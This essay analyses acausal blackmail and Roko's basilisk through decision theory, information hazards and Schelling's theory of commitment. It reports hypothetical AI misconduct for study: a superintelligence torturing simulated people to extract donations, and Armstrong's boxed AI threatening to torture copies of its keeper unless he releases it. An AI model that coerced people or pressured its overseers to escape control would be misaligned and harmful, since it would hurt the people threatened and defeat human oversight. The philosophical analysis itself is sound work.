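Alice's own decision theory matters less than you might expect. She acts before Bob does, so her payment has an ordinary causal effect on how he treats her. A follower of CDT who is sure that Bob will punish refusal therefore has a reason to pay. It is Bob who needs a link without causation, because he has to treat his later decision as bearing on her earlier one. So Alice doesn't become safe from Bob just by rejecting FDT and UDT. (If Bob lived somewhere that nothing she does could affect, she would need such a link too.)

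### The Baron and the Countess

Armstrong (2010), in *The Blackmail Equation*, described a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop some months before Roko's post. Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude have had an affair. If the Baron reveals it, each of them loses 100. If the Countess pays him to keep quiet, 10 passes from her to him. She chooses first, and the Baron can make his response depend on what she does, which gives him four tactics:

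| The Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't | Her better choice | Baron gets | Countess gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not-a-word | Silent | Silent | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Silent | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveal | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The Baron considers each tactic in turn, assuming that the Countess will foresee it and treat it as settled. This lets him avoid the regress of simulating someone who is simulating him. Only blackmail gets him any money, so he chooses it and she pays.

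If she refused, the Baron would have to ruin himself for nothing. But she doesn't refuse, so he never has to carry out the threat. Armstrong notes that the Baron could add burning down his own palace to the threat, and this would make no difference as long as he could really commit to it. Unlike a trader, who has to give something up every time a trade succeeds, a threatener loses something only when a threat fails.

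The threat works only if the Baron and the Countess know each other's source code, the Countess treats his tactic as a fact she can't influence, and he knows that she does. Yudkowsky called the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage", and two agents can't both have it over each other. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has it over you, because she fills the box according to your choice and you can't make your choice depend on how she fills it.

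But in the model, people other than blackmailers can also take this position. Armstrong imagines the Countess's brother, an archduke, taking the same position toward the Baron by resolving to shoot him if he blackmails her. The model shows that a threat works on a Countess who reasons as it describes, but she might do better to reason differently.

### When a threat is worth obeying and worth making

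The Countess is certain of the Baron's tactic, and he is certain she will pay. With a distant threatener, neither side could be so sure, so the reasoning would have to include probabilities.

Take the target first. Complying costs her something for certain, while refusing costs her something only if the threatener exists and carries out the punishment. She does better to comply if:

P(threatener exists) × P(punishment if she refuses) × loss > cost of complying

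Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the threatener exists and an even chance that it would punish her for refusing. She would lose 1,000,000 if punished and 100 if she complied. Refusing then has an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500, so by this calculation she should comply.

The expected loss depends largely on the size of the threatened loss. If the threatened loss were 10,000,000, the expected loss would still be 500 with only one chance in ten thousand that the threatener exists. A threatener that can make its punishment worse with little extra effort can therefore offset a lot of doubt.

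The formula applies only if complying keeps the target safe. If the threatener might punish her anyway, she should count only how much complying lowers the probability of punishment, and against a blabbermouth it doesn't lower it at all. If complying would also help bring the threatener into existence, she should use the probability that it will exist if she refuses.

Now take the threatener. Suppose each target who complies is worth 100 to it, and punishing each one who refuses costs it 5. Without the threat, none of them would have helped. Let p be the share of targets who comply because of the threat. The rest, 1 − p, refuse and the threatener punishes them all. Its average gain per target is 100p − 5(1 − p), so the threat pays if:

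- 100p − 5(1 − p) > 0
- 105p > 5
- p > 5/105, or about 4.8%

So the threat can fail with 95 targets out of 100 and still be worth making. In general, p, the probability that the target complies, has to exceed L/(L + G), where L is what the threatener loses by punishing and G is what it gains from compliance. The Baron loses 100 by revealing the affair and gains 10 from hush money, so p has to exceed 100/110, or about 91%. Threats are most attractive to agents that lose little by punishing.

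The threatener also doesn't need to punish everyone who refuses. In the target's example, suppose it punishes 11% of them at random and the targets know this. The expected cost of refusing is then 0.001 × 0.11 × 1,000,000 = 110, which is still more than the 100 it costs to comply. The threatener now spends an average of only 0.55 on each refusal, so the threat pays once a little over half a percent of targets comply. (It would save even more by punishing nobody and letting people believe otherwise.)

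The 4.8% threshold applies to the policy as a whole. Once a particular target has refused, punishing her loses the threatener 5 and gains it nothing, even if the policy does well overall. A threatener that follows CDT will consider only that loss when the time comes, so it won't punish her.

### Roko's post

On 23 July 2010, Roko, then a prolific contributor to LessWrong, published a post called "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Yudkowsky deleted it within hours, but *Roko's basilisk* (2021), a RationalWiki article, reproduces a long extract.

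The post was about a problem for donors to the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which hoped to make sure that the first superintelligent AI would be good for humanity. Yudkowsky had proposed that such an AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if their values had developed as they would wish. A day earlier, Roko had written about how hard it was for donors to give everything they could without neglecting the people they loved.

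Roko's argument begins by supposing that the institute's hopes come true and a benevolent superintelligence becomes powerful enough to run the world, which makes it a "singleton". The threat therefore comes from the AI that the donors wanted, not from the malevolent machine that some people picture.

He then supposes that this AI cares about how people behaved before it existed. More money for reducing existential risks, those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, would make a good outcome more likely. The AI's earlier arrival would also be valuable in itself. According to RationalWiki's article, more than 150,000 people die every day, some of whom such an AI could have saved. If it could prevent all those deaths, arriving a minute earlier would save about a hundred lives.

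Roko argued that the AI might therefore have precommitted to punish people who knew about existential risks but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. The threat would give those people a reason to donate more. "Precommitted" is an odd word here, since the AI, like Bob, can't bind itself before it exists. Roko relied instead on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, and described the AI as an "acausal decision-maker".

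Roko imagined a future of plenty for people who had never heard of existential risks, and a "living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those already trying to help. He admitted this would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

Finally, Roko thought that the AI would be especially likely to punish people who had considered this possibility. According to LessWrong's entry, he reasoned that they were more likely to be able to simulate the AI's source code in their minds, as Alice does with Bob's. The threatener's inequality also supports this conclusion. Someone who has never thought of the threat can't comply because of it, so p is zero and a policy of punishing such people would use resources without benefiting the AI. The threat does work on someone frightened enough to give more. Roko noticed that giving more in response therefore made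 a person's situation worse, unless they gave everything.

Roko offered a way out, which is the trick in the title of his post. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so if you buy a lottery ticket, some version of you wins. Roko suggested that if you had firmly committed to donating all the winnings, you would have kept your side of the bargain for the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing this, he answered "sure".

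The trick is weak even if you accept the physics. Lotteries pay out less than they take in, so your average donation across all the branches would be less than the price of the ticket. An AI that cares about how much money reaches the cause would rather you had donated the ticket money.

### Would a benevolent AI make the threat?

The threat is harder to justify if the AI is benevolent. In the earlier example, the threatener lost 5 by punishing someone, which covered only the resources it used. A benevolent AI would also have to count the suffering of the person it punished. If it gave her loss of 1,000,000 full weight, it would lose 1,000,005 with each punishment. With only 100 to gain from each person who complied, it would benefit overall only if about 99.99% of targets complied. If half of them complied, as Roko's remark about the less generous half might suggest, each compliance would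 have to do at least as much good as a punishment does harm.

That is why the large benefits of an earlier or more likely good outcome matter so much to Roko's argument. But those are benefits of the whole project, and the argument depends on how much difference one donor's extra money makes. According to RationalWiki's article, the novelist Charles Stross objects that if a superintelligence arises by repeatedly improving a simpler AI, people alive today will have only a very indirect part in creating it. He compares punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having descendants.

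Bob both rewards and punishes, but the only reward in Roko's post is escaping punishment. This may be because a benevolent AI already intends to give everyone a very good life. It would then have little extra to offer its supporters, unless it held something back from everyone else.

Yudkowsky thought it obvious that an AI based on CEV would never torture people for failing to help it, because torture and blackmail conflict with common human values. In a comment quoted in RationalWiki's article, he put the probability of a friendly AI doing this at about zero. If he expected it from some design, he added, "I would just build a different AI instead".

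His reply works against anyone who assumes that CEV would lead to torture, but it doesn't rule out that another well-meaning design could. An AI that only added up welfare, with no rule against using people in this way, might accept the bargain if it increased total welfare. Whether CEV would work that way depends on what people's considered values turn out to be, and the extract from Roko's post contains no argument that people with those values would endorse torture.

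### What Roko concluded

Roko and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that would torture people for not donating should not be built. Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, stresses this because popular accounts often get it backwards. They describe an argument that you should help create the AI, or fund the people creating it, so that it won't punish you. *Business Insider*, for example, concluded that you had better help the robots make the world a better place, or they would kill you.

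Gerard, a commenter on Roko's post, objected that threats of torture would bring a "bloodthirsty pitchfork-wielding mob" to the institute's gates rather than donations. Roko replied, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted the institute to replace CEV with a design that couldn't use punishment to influence people working to reduce existential risks.

Bensinger explains the misreading as a confusion between "P implies Q" and "P, therefore Q". Roko claimed that if people built an AI of this kind, it would punish those who hadn't donated enough. He thought that outcome unacceptable, so he argued against building the AI. A reader who assumes the AI will be built can treat the same claim as a reason to donate, but Bensinger notes that the accounts describing it as a fundraising argument don't cite anyone who used it that way.

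The misreading persisted in the 2021 version of RationalWiki's article, which introduces the basilisk as suggesting that people should support developing such an AI, although it later mentions that Roko wanted to point out a possible flaw in CEV. Some of the confusion comes from the post itself, because Roko argued against building the AI but also proposed a lottery trick to satisfy its demands in case someone built it anyway.

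Gerard's objection also points to an omission in the threatener's inequality, which covers targets who comply or refuse but not those who fight back. Suppose that 10% of targets respond by working against the AI, and that each does it 100 units of damage. The AI then gains from the threat only if 100p − 5(1 − p) is greater than 10, so p has to exceed 15/105, or about 14%. If as many people fight the AI as help it, and each does as much harm as a helper does good, the AI can never gain from the threat.

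### Whether the punishment would reach the target

An AI that arrives within your lifetime could punish you directly, but Roko's threat was also meant to work on people who might die before the AI existed. For those people, the usual proposal is that the AI would run simulations of them, detailed enough to be conscious, and punish the simulations. According to RationalWiki's account of Roko's post, the AI might first simulate people to predict what they would do, and then punish the simulations for it.

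RationalWiki's editors doubt that an AI could make a good enough copy, since most of the information about a person who died long ago no longer exists. A rough copy built from emails and other records might still predict whether you would give in to a threat, but it would be much harder to believe that this copy was you.

You may not consider even a perfect copy of you to be the same person as you. If the AI tortures the copy after your death, someone suffers terribly, but the copy's experiences differ from yours as soon as the torture begins. On this view you have no selfish reason to comply, and an AI that knew you held it would gain nothing from the threat.

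According to RationalWiki's article, Yudkowsky thinks a person is a pattern of information that could run on different hardware, and that another instance of the pattern is just as much you as the one reading this. Many of the people the basilisk frightened seem to have agreed. If you accept this view, you should care about what happens to a copy of you the way you care about your own future.

You might also care about the copy without thinking it is you. Mitchell Porter, who discussed the basilisk on Reddit, made up an AI called Egbert that will torture puppies unless a man called Tom buys the complete works of the science fiction writer Robert Sheckley. Tom wouldn't be harmed himself, but the threat gives him a reason to buy the books if he cares enough about puppies. An altruist could respond the same way to a threat against her copy or a stranger. The threat can therefore work whichever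 theory of personal identity is true, as long as the threatener can harm something the target cares about.

A stronger reply to the objection from identity is that you can't tell whether you are the copy. Roko didn't use this reply, but Armstrong had introduced it in a February 2010 post about an AI that its makers keep in a box. The AI tells its keeper that it is running many copies of him, all in exactly his situation, and that it will torture any copy that refuses to let it out. Each copy seems to himself to be the original. If there are 99 copies and one original, and you have no evidence about which you are, you should apparently assign a 99% probability to being a copy. Saying that the copy isn't you no longer helps, because you may be the one about to suffer.

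This reply needs the AI to do more than torture a copy. It has to simulate you while you are still making up your mind, with the same memories and surroundings, and then punish the same copy that refused. You also have to allow for the possibility that there is no such AI. If you give it one chance in a thousand of existing, the simplest calculation puts the probability that you are one of its 99 copies at 0.001 × 0.99, or just under one in a thousand. (Some theories of how to reason about your own place in the world let a large number of copies raise the probability that the AI exists, which would push this figure up.)

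RationalWiki's editors suggest that the AI also couldn't rule out being in a simulation, run by something more powerful that wants to see whether it will torture people. That would give the AI a reason not to torture anyone, but only if it thought the simulators were more likely to punish torturers than reward them.

The use of copies also conflicts with another part of Roko's argument. If a good enough simulation of you is you, the AI could bring back people who died before it arrived, as RationalWiki's article points out. Their deaths would then be much less of a loss, and so would a delay in the AI's arrival. Too little information may survive to bring most of the dead back, but then the AI also couldn't bring back most of the people it would otherwise punish. Roko's other reason, that donations make a good outcome more likely, avoids this problem because an AI that never exists can't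 bring anybody back.

### The premises

A threat from an agent that the target can't contact depends on all of these claims:

1. The threatener exists or will exist, or is at least likely enough to exist for the target to take it into account.
2. Choices can be linked without causation, and the threatener acts on such links, so that its decision to punish bears on what the target has already done.
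3. The target knows enough about the threatener for her choice to depend on what it would really do.
4. The threatener knows enough about the target to tell whether she refused, and whether the threat could have changed her mind.
5. Enough targets give in because of the threat, when they could have refused all such threats.
6. The help that the threatener gains outweighs the damage from people whom the threat turns against it.
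7. The threatener follows through when a target refuses.
8. The punishment reaches the target, either directly or through a copy that she is, might be or cares about.
9. The expected loss from refusing is greater than the cost of complying, even after the target has allowed for other possible agents that would punish her for complying.

Roko's version also depends on these:

10. A benevolent superintelligence would be willing to torture some people for the benefit of others, and its builders would fail to prevent this.
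11. One person's extra donations would bring the AI forward, or make a good outcome more likely, by enough to outweigh the suffering it inflicts.
12. The AI would have no less harmful way of getting the same help.
13. People who have thought about the threat are more likely to face punishment than people who haven't.

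## Why the idea would be dangerous only if it were correct

If a future AI would be more likely to punish people who have thought about Roko's threat, anyone who explains the threat to you puts you in danger. If no AI would do this, the explanation leaves you as safe from AIs as you were before. This is why people call the idea dangerous only if it is correct. The danger is unusual because it falls on the person who learns the idea.

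### True information that does harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. False information can also hurt people, for example by persuading them that a carcinogenic drug is safe, but his definition excludes it.

One of his examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. It also has to be correct to be dangerous, since a faulty sequence is no use to somebody who wants to make the pathogen. But the danger is to everyone a malicious reader might infect, and reading the sequence doesn't put you at any special risk. It therefore helps to share the sequence only with people you trust, and one of them can safely check whether it is accurate.

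Neither precaution works for an idea that endangers whoever understands it. A trustworthy expert would be at least as exposed as anyone else, because she would have to think the idea through in detail to find out whether it is correct, and doing so might put her at risk.

Bostrom calls information that turns its owner into a target a "knowing-too-much hazard". In 1932 Stalin's second wife apparently killed herself, and officials attributed her death to appendicitis. The people who knew the real cause were then in grave danger. Two doctors who had refused to sign the false death certificate later received death sentences in a supposedly unrelated trial.

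Roko's threat fits this category if the AI singles out people who know about it. But Stalin's government had its own reasons to fear what the doctors knew, whereas Roko's AI would care about your knowledge only because it makes you responsive to threats. Bostrom's remarks on ordinary blackmail are closer to Roko's case. A blackmailer can't succeed until his target believes he has something damaging to reveal, so she is safe as long as she doesn't know.

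Bostrom compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A blindfolded driver can't judge when to swerve, which may convince the other driver to swerve first. The blindfolded driver would lose this advantage if he could see. Bostrom calls the risk of losing an advantage in this way a "commitment hazard". Someone who has never heard of a threat is like the blindfolded driver, because they can't give in to it.

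Even if Roko's reasoning is wrong, his post might still be an information hazard, though not of the kind he had in mind. Bostrom imagines a man, Bob, who does whatever a scripture tells him but hasn't yet read its command to drink sea water. If you tell him about the command, you give him true information about a false doctrine, and he drinks the sea water. Bostrom calls this an "ideological hazard". Similarly, it is true that Roko made his argument, and learning this could harm someone who shares enough of his assumptions, even if no AI would ever punish her. Bostrom also has a category for information that simply makes people unhappy.

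Roko's threat could harm you only if another agent found out that you understood it and then acted on that. The name "basilisk" can obscure this. According to LessWrong's entry, the writer David Langford first used the word for harmful information in his 1988 story "BLIT", in which vandals spray a mind-erasing image on walls. An image like that would hurt you whatever you believed. Something a little like it happened in 1997, when a flickering scene in a Japanese cartoon sent 685 children to hospital, though Bostrom notes that some viewers' symptoms may have been hysteria.

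### Why ignorance would protect you

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) shows how a person can lose by becoming reachable. His example is Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo, ruling in the Duke's place, intends to execute a prisoner. He could also torture the prisoner but has no reason to. Then the prisoner's sister arrives to beg for his life. Angelo proposes a dishonourable bargain, and when she declines it, he threatens to torture her brother unless she submits to him. Angelo has no more interest in the torture than before, but he now has someone to threaten with it, so she would have been better off staying at home.

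One of Schelling's games makes the same point in numbers. Column chooses left or right, and then Row, having seen her choice, picks top or bottom:

| | Column chooses left | Column chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses top | Row 2, Column 5 | Row 1, Column 0 |
| Row chooses bottom | Row 0, Column 1 | Row 5, Column 2 |

Column chooses left, because Row will then do best by choosing top, which gives her 5. Suppose Row can bind himself to bottom before she moves, with a penalty large enough to hold him to it. If she sees him do this, she knows left will get her only 1, so she chooses right and gets 2. Row's payoff rises from 2 to 5.

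Column has lost 3 because Row could count on her finding out that he had bound himself. If he knew that she couldn't see what he did, he wouldn't bind himself, because doing so would leave him with 0 instead of 2. Once he has bound himself, though, she is better off knowing, because otherwise she would choose left and get 1.

Knowing about acausal blackmail puts you in danger only if an AI's treatment of you depends on what you know, or on what it expects you to know. If the AI were going to punish everyone who hadn't helped it, including people who had never heard of it, hearing about it would be a useful warning.

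Ignorance of a threat protects you only if the threatener knows you are ignorant. Schelling points out that a threatener who wrongly thinks his threat was received may end up having to carry it out, which is bad for both sides. He therefore recommends that soldiers facing a riot avoid eye contact and not blush at the jeers, to show that no messages are reaching them. A person who has never heard of Roko's basilisk can't show this ignorance to an AI that doesn't exist yet, so the AI would have to infer from surviving evidence who had known about the threat.

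Knowing that a threat exists doesn't always make you vulnerable to it. A witness in custody may guess that somebody will hurt him unless he lies, but it is hard to intimidate him into a particular lie if nobody can tell him what to say. A voter may know what a thug wants and still be safe, because a secret ballot stops him from proving how he voted. Schelling stresses that the secrecy has to be compulsory. If voters could choose to show their ballots, the thug could demand to see them.

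In ordinary extortion, the threatener communicates the threat to the victim. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture from 1959, describes a game in which the victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can then accept that choice or punish it. Punishing would usually hurt the threatener or be irrational, so threats tend to be implausible, and the threatener has to convince the victim that he might carry his out.

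An agent that has no contact with you can't threaten you directly. You would have to imagine the agent, work out what it wants and convince yourself that it would carry out the punishment. Refusing to communicate wouldn't protect you, because the agent never sends you a message. This is why people who take the danger seriously believe it comes from thinking about the agent.

### What would have to be correct

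"Dangerous only if correct" is ambiguous, because people disagree about what has to be correct. They might mean any of these claims:

| What has to be true | Who is at risk | What would remove the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Some future agent will punish informed people who refuse to help | Everyone who has heard of the threat and refuses | Never hearing of it, complying, or preventing anyone from building the agent |
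| The hearer accepts the decision theory behind the threat | Only people who accept it | Rejecting that theory |
| Enough hearers would give in to make the threat worthwhile | Everyone the agent can't distinguish from those who would give in | Getting more people to refuse, or being recognisable as someone who will |

If the agent will really punish people who understood the argument and didn't help, their opinion of the argument makes no difference. Someone who finds it ridiculous, or has a clever objection to it, is in as much danger as someone who loses sleep over it.

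The journalist David Auerbach argued that the danger depends on the hearer's beliefs. In a 2014 article for *Slate*, which LessWrong's entry quotes, he wrote that if you have committed yourself to timeless decision theory, thinking about this sort of trade "literally makes it more likely to happen". The AI would see that blackmail works on you and so would blackmail you. He said the basilisk is no threat to you if you don't accept the theories behind it and feel no temptation to obey it.

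Auerbach is right that a threatener has nothing to gain from someone who won't give in, but whether someone gives in doesn't depend on their decision theory in the way he suggests. Roko's Alice, for example, can have a reason to pay Bob even if she follows causal decision theory. And someone who accepts timeless decision theory might still refuse every threat, as Yudkowsky thought they should. Being willing to give in makes someone a worthwhile target, and people can be willing or unwilling under either theory. Timeless decision theory might still matter indirectly, because people who accept it may find it easier to believe that an AI would carry out a punishment that can't change the past.

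Auerbach's version also makes the idea dangerous to people who believe it, which is different from being dangerous if correct. A reader could become a tempting target by accepting a mistaken decision theory, or be safe despite rejecting the correct one.

Your safety may also depend on what other hearers do. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can spend $500 to destroy all of Bob's money, and she threatens to do so unless he sends her $1,000. If she always carries out the threat when Bob refuses, she profits on average as long as the chance that he gives in is above one third (500/1,500). Now suppose Alice makes the same threat to each person in a large crowd and can't tell who would pay. If 40% would pay, the threat is worth making, and the people who would never pay lose their money because others would.

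Spreading the idea could therefore make its hearers safer, depending on who hears it. The earlier threatener gains 100 from each person who complies and loses 5 on each person it punishes. Suppose 1,000 people have heard of the threat and 60 of them would comply. The threatener would gain 6,000 and lose 4,700, so the threat is worth making. If another 1,000 people then hear of it and only 20 of them would comply, the threatener would gain 8,000 and lose 9,600 in total, so it does better to threaten nobody. However, if it could tell the two groups apart, it would threaten only the first 1,000.

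*Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* points out that a government dealing with many hijackers has its own reason to hold out, since paying one would encourage the rest. Holding out is harder for a group of people who all face the same threatener. If a single AI threatens thousands of people, each refusal makes the threat slightly less profitable, which helps all of them, but only the person who refuses is punished for it.

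### Why trade worries people too

A distant agent that wanted to threaten you would need you to know the same things about it as one that wanted to trade with you. You may not find out which kind it is until you have thought about it in enough detail to be a possible target.

Yudkowsky replied to Roko's post with an angry comment, which LessWrong's entry reproduces. He told Roko, in capital letters, not to think "in sufficient detail" about superintelligences that might be considering blackmail, because doing so was the only thing that could give them a motive to carry it out. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about them this way knew the necessary details, and he wasn't sure that he knew them himself.

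Yudkowsky thought an obvious solution was to make beneficial acausal trades and ignore blackmail, but nobody had yet proved that this would work. Until someone did, he wanted people to avoid the subject. If any acausal trade turned out to be worth making, a friendly AI could make it for us later. He added that such an AI would probably also undo the effects of anything people had done under real blackmail, so that threateners would gain nothing.

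You lose little by waiting if doubt about your partners shrinks the gains from trade as quickly as it does in Armstrong's model. The warning also applies less to evidential cooperation in large worlds, which requires only a rough idea of what distant agents value, not a model of any particular one. But this might not be very reassuring to Treutlein, who sees no principled line between that kind of cooperation and trade by mutual simulation.

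It is less clear that deliberately not thinking about a threat would protect you. Schelling describes a driver at a junction where a policeman is directing traffic. If the driver clearly sees a signal and ignores it, the policeman more or less has to give him a ticket. If he never looks, the policeman may think him stupid and let him go. An AI might instead punish people who had avoided finding out what it would do. But that policy would influence only people who had worked out that the AI had adopted it, so perhaps you could avoid thinking about that as well.

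Roko's readers are in a more awkward position because they already know what the AI is supposed to want from them. They can't return to the ignorance of a witness who doesn't know what to say. At most they can avoid working out whether the AI would carry out its threat, and this helps only if the AI can tell that they haven't worked it out.

### When an idea has no benefit

Yudkowsky's later explanation for deleting Roko's post doesn't require the threat to be at all likely. In comments on Reddit, also quoted in LessWrong's entry, he said it had never occurred to him that Roko's version might be right, but he was afraid that some unknown variant might be. He thought it was wrong to expose readers to any variant, since none could do them any good. This meant that the basilisk's "probability of being true was irrelevant".

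You can check this with a short calculation. Let q be the probability that some AI would punish a reader because she had read the idea, H the harm to her if it did, and b the benefit to her of reading it. On average, showing her the idea is good for her if:

b > q × H

If b is zero, this is false for every q above zero, so Yudkowsky is right that you don't need to estimate q. But if b is even slightly above zero, you need to estimate it. Suppose H is 1,000,000 and the idea gives her an interesting hour worth 1. She should read it if the probability of punishment is below one in a million. If it teaches her something worth 100, the limit rises to one in ten thousand.

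So his conclusion requires the idea to have no benefit at all, and it seems to have some. LessWrong's entry notes that if timeless or updateless decision theory did recommend giving in to blackmail, this would suggest that it isn't the right theory of rational choice. That would be useful to know, especially for anyone planning to build an AI that used it. A comment on *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* calls preoccupation with the basilisk a bad use of most people's time, but still accepts that the thought experiment could stimulate progress on some fundamental questions.

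Roko also wanted to argue against building a certain kind of AI. If he was right about how it would behave, his warning might have stopped people from building it. The warning would then be most useful in the same circumstances in which it was most harmful.

Suppose that 1,000 people would think of the threat without Roko's help, and that the AI would punish all of them. Publishing the argument exposes another 1,000 people, but gives some chance r that nobody builds the AI. If q is now the probability that the argument is correct, the expected number of victims is q × 1,000 without publication and q × (1 − r) × 2,000 with it. Publishing is better if r is above one half. Here too q makes no difference, because it appears on both sides, but the answer can favour publishing.

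Yudkowsky could reply that nobody needed the warning, since he was sure that an AI based on CEV wouldn't behave like this. If Roko disagreed, he could have written privately to the people who might build the AI, which would have given him the same chance of stopping them without exposing a thousand strangers. Private disclosure can fail, though, because the people warned may be the least inclined to accept the warning.

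Another objection is that Yudkowsky's rule would suppress any frightening conjecture. Anyone can make up a being that torments people for having read about it, and you can't prove that the being will never exist. If you doubt the story, the inventor can always describe a worse torment.

The rule can be defended because it covers only ideas that can do nothing for you except put you at risk. Most frightening conjectures aren't like this. A warning about an epidemic lets you prepare for it, and you have to weigh that benefit against the distress it causes. Very little is lost when a website deletes an idea with no such benefit, such as a story about a ghost that haunts anyone who reads it.

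The rule is harder to defend when a conjecture is tied to a subject worth discussing. Yudkowsky was worried about a whole class of variants, including some nobody had thought of yet, and it is hard to keep people away from those without also discouraging useful work on blackmail and decision theory. The rule also requires somebody to judge that an idea has no benefit. Bostrom warns that policies for restricting information have often served special interests, and says that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders ask for secrecy. He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it.

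### Whether to publish a refutation

Silence can't protect you once you have heard the argument, but a good refutation might. Bostrom suggests that when the danger comes from partial information, the best response may be to provide more. If the threat is worth making only when enough people give in, a refutation that persuades people to refuse makes all of them safer, even if it contains a mistake. A persuasive defence of the argument would make them less safe.

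Yudkowsky was uneasy about publishing a refutation. In a 2014 Reddit thread, he explained why he thought Roko's threat would fail, then said he had written this "with some reluctance". He couldn't see a way round the obstacle he had described, but he worried that pointing it out might help somebody else find one. He thought that experts should never discuss such ideas, even to explain why a particular version doesn't work. He also held back further objections in case there was a flaw in the ones he had given. As far as he knew, the basilisk didn't work and nobody had come to harm from it.

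The same concern arises with weapons, since explaining to a would-be bomb-maker why his device won't go off tells him what to fix. But he wants a working bomb, whereas anyone who repaired Roko's argument would be the first person it endangered. Yudkowsky asked why anybody would go to so much trouble to give a blackmailer an incentive. One answer is in his angry 2010 comment, where he complained that people cared more about sounding intelligent to their friends than about keeping quiet. Roko had published an idea that he thought might endanger its readers, so somebody else could plausibly publish an improvement.

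But readers couldn't check the objections that Yudkowsky held back, so they had to take his word that these other obstacles existed. Someone who was already frightened might well have taken the secrecy as a sign that the danger was real. Bostrom notes a similar effect among enemies, who may infer that an idea is valuable when someone tries to conceal it.

Some objections are also more likely than others to help someone repair the threat. Yudkowsky's main point in 2014 was that nobody on Earth knew enough to make themselves vulnerable to this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. A determined reader can learn from this what is missing, and that knowledge might become available one day, for example if the developers of a powerful AI published its design. An objection based on the targets' refusal to give in is safer to publish, because it doesn't reveal a missing part that someone could supply,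 and a threatener has less to gain as more people are convinced by it.

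## Whether choices can be linked without causation

To trade with an agent you can never affect, you have to treat your choice as bearing on that agent's choice. To have a reason to punish you, Roko's AI has to treat its decision as bearing on what you did before it existed. Causal decision theorists think both are mistakes.

### The causal objection

In 1981 David Lewis gave CDT a formula that makes the objection easy to see. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he based it on "dependency hypotheses", each of which is a complete account of how the things you care about do and don't depend causally on what you do now. With K for a dependency hypothesis:

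EU(A) = the sum, over every K, of P(K) × U(K and A)

The formula uses the unconditional probability P(K) because your act can't change which dependency hypothesis is true. Under every dependency hypothesis in the 100-unit example, the other agent either gives whatever you do or keeps whatever you do. Keeping is worth 50 more to you in both cases, so the formula favours keeping.

A causal decision theorist can agree that your giving would be excellent evidence that the other agent gives, but she denies that this is a reason to give. In the encyclopedia's terms, cooperating with a psychological twin is auspicious but not efficacious, because it is a sign that the twin will cooperate but does not cause her to. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) quote Lewis's complaint that people who act for the sake of such signs follow "an irrational policy of managing the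 news". They count Lewis and James Joyce among the many philosophers who think it rational to defect even against a perfect copy of yourself.

Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers leave Newcomb's problem richer, but they hold that the problem rewards irrational people. They can say the same about traders. If you live in a universe full of agents who give because they think alike, a causal decision theorist can call that good luck and still advise you to keep your 100 units.

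The disagreement may be more about what would happen if you chose differently than about causation. According to the encyclopedia, Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that CDT should be called "counterfactual decision theory", since its guiding idea is to choose the option that would have the best outcome if you took it, though Dmitri Gallow thinks the new name is unnecessary. Causal theorists say that if you had given, the distant agent would still have acted the same way, while followers of FDT say it might have acted differently.

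### How philosophers divide

The PhilPapers survey of 2020 asked professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on LessWrong, compares the answers of all the philosophers with those of specialists in decision theory:

| Group | Number who answered | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |

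The other 30% of philosophers didn't simply pick one of the two options. Among the specialists, the percentages represent about 35 people on one side and 10 on the other. The post's author calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong". Decision theorists may know the arguments better than other philosophers, or people who find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to enter the field. The survey covered only Newcomb's problem, and a philosopher can one-box without accepting a more elaborate idea like acausal trade.

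FDT has had a cooler reception than one-boxing. Wolfgang Schwarz wrote *On Functional Decision Theory* after refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He had recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. *The Journal of Philosophy* did publish another paper on FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020). But the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog says no academic decision theorists accept FDT. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (Bentham's Bulldog 2026), posted that June, he says he had at first counted Levinstein as a supporter, but was mistaken.

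### The evidential and functional replies

A follower of EDT replies that she wants good outcomes, and her own choice is some of the best evidence she has about which outcome she will get. The link between choice and outcome doesn't have to be perfect, as the 100-unit example showed.

But Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit an agent who reasons like this. A wealthy AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would lose it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts perfectly whether the AI would pay her $100 million if she asked. She sends a request, explaining all this, in only two cases:

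- There is no scandal, and the AI will pay.
- There is a scandal, and the AI won't pay.

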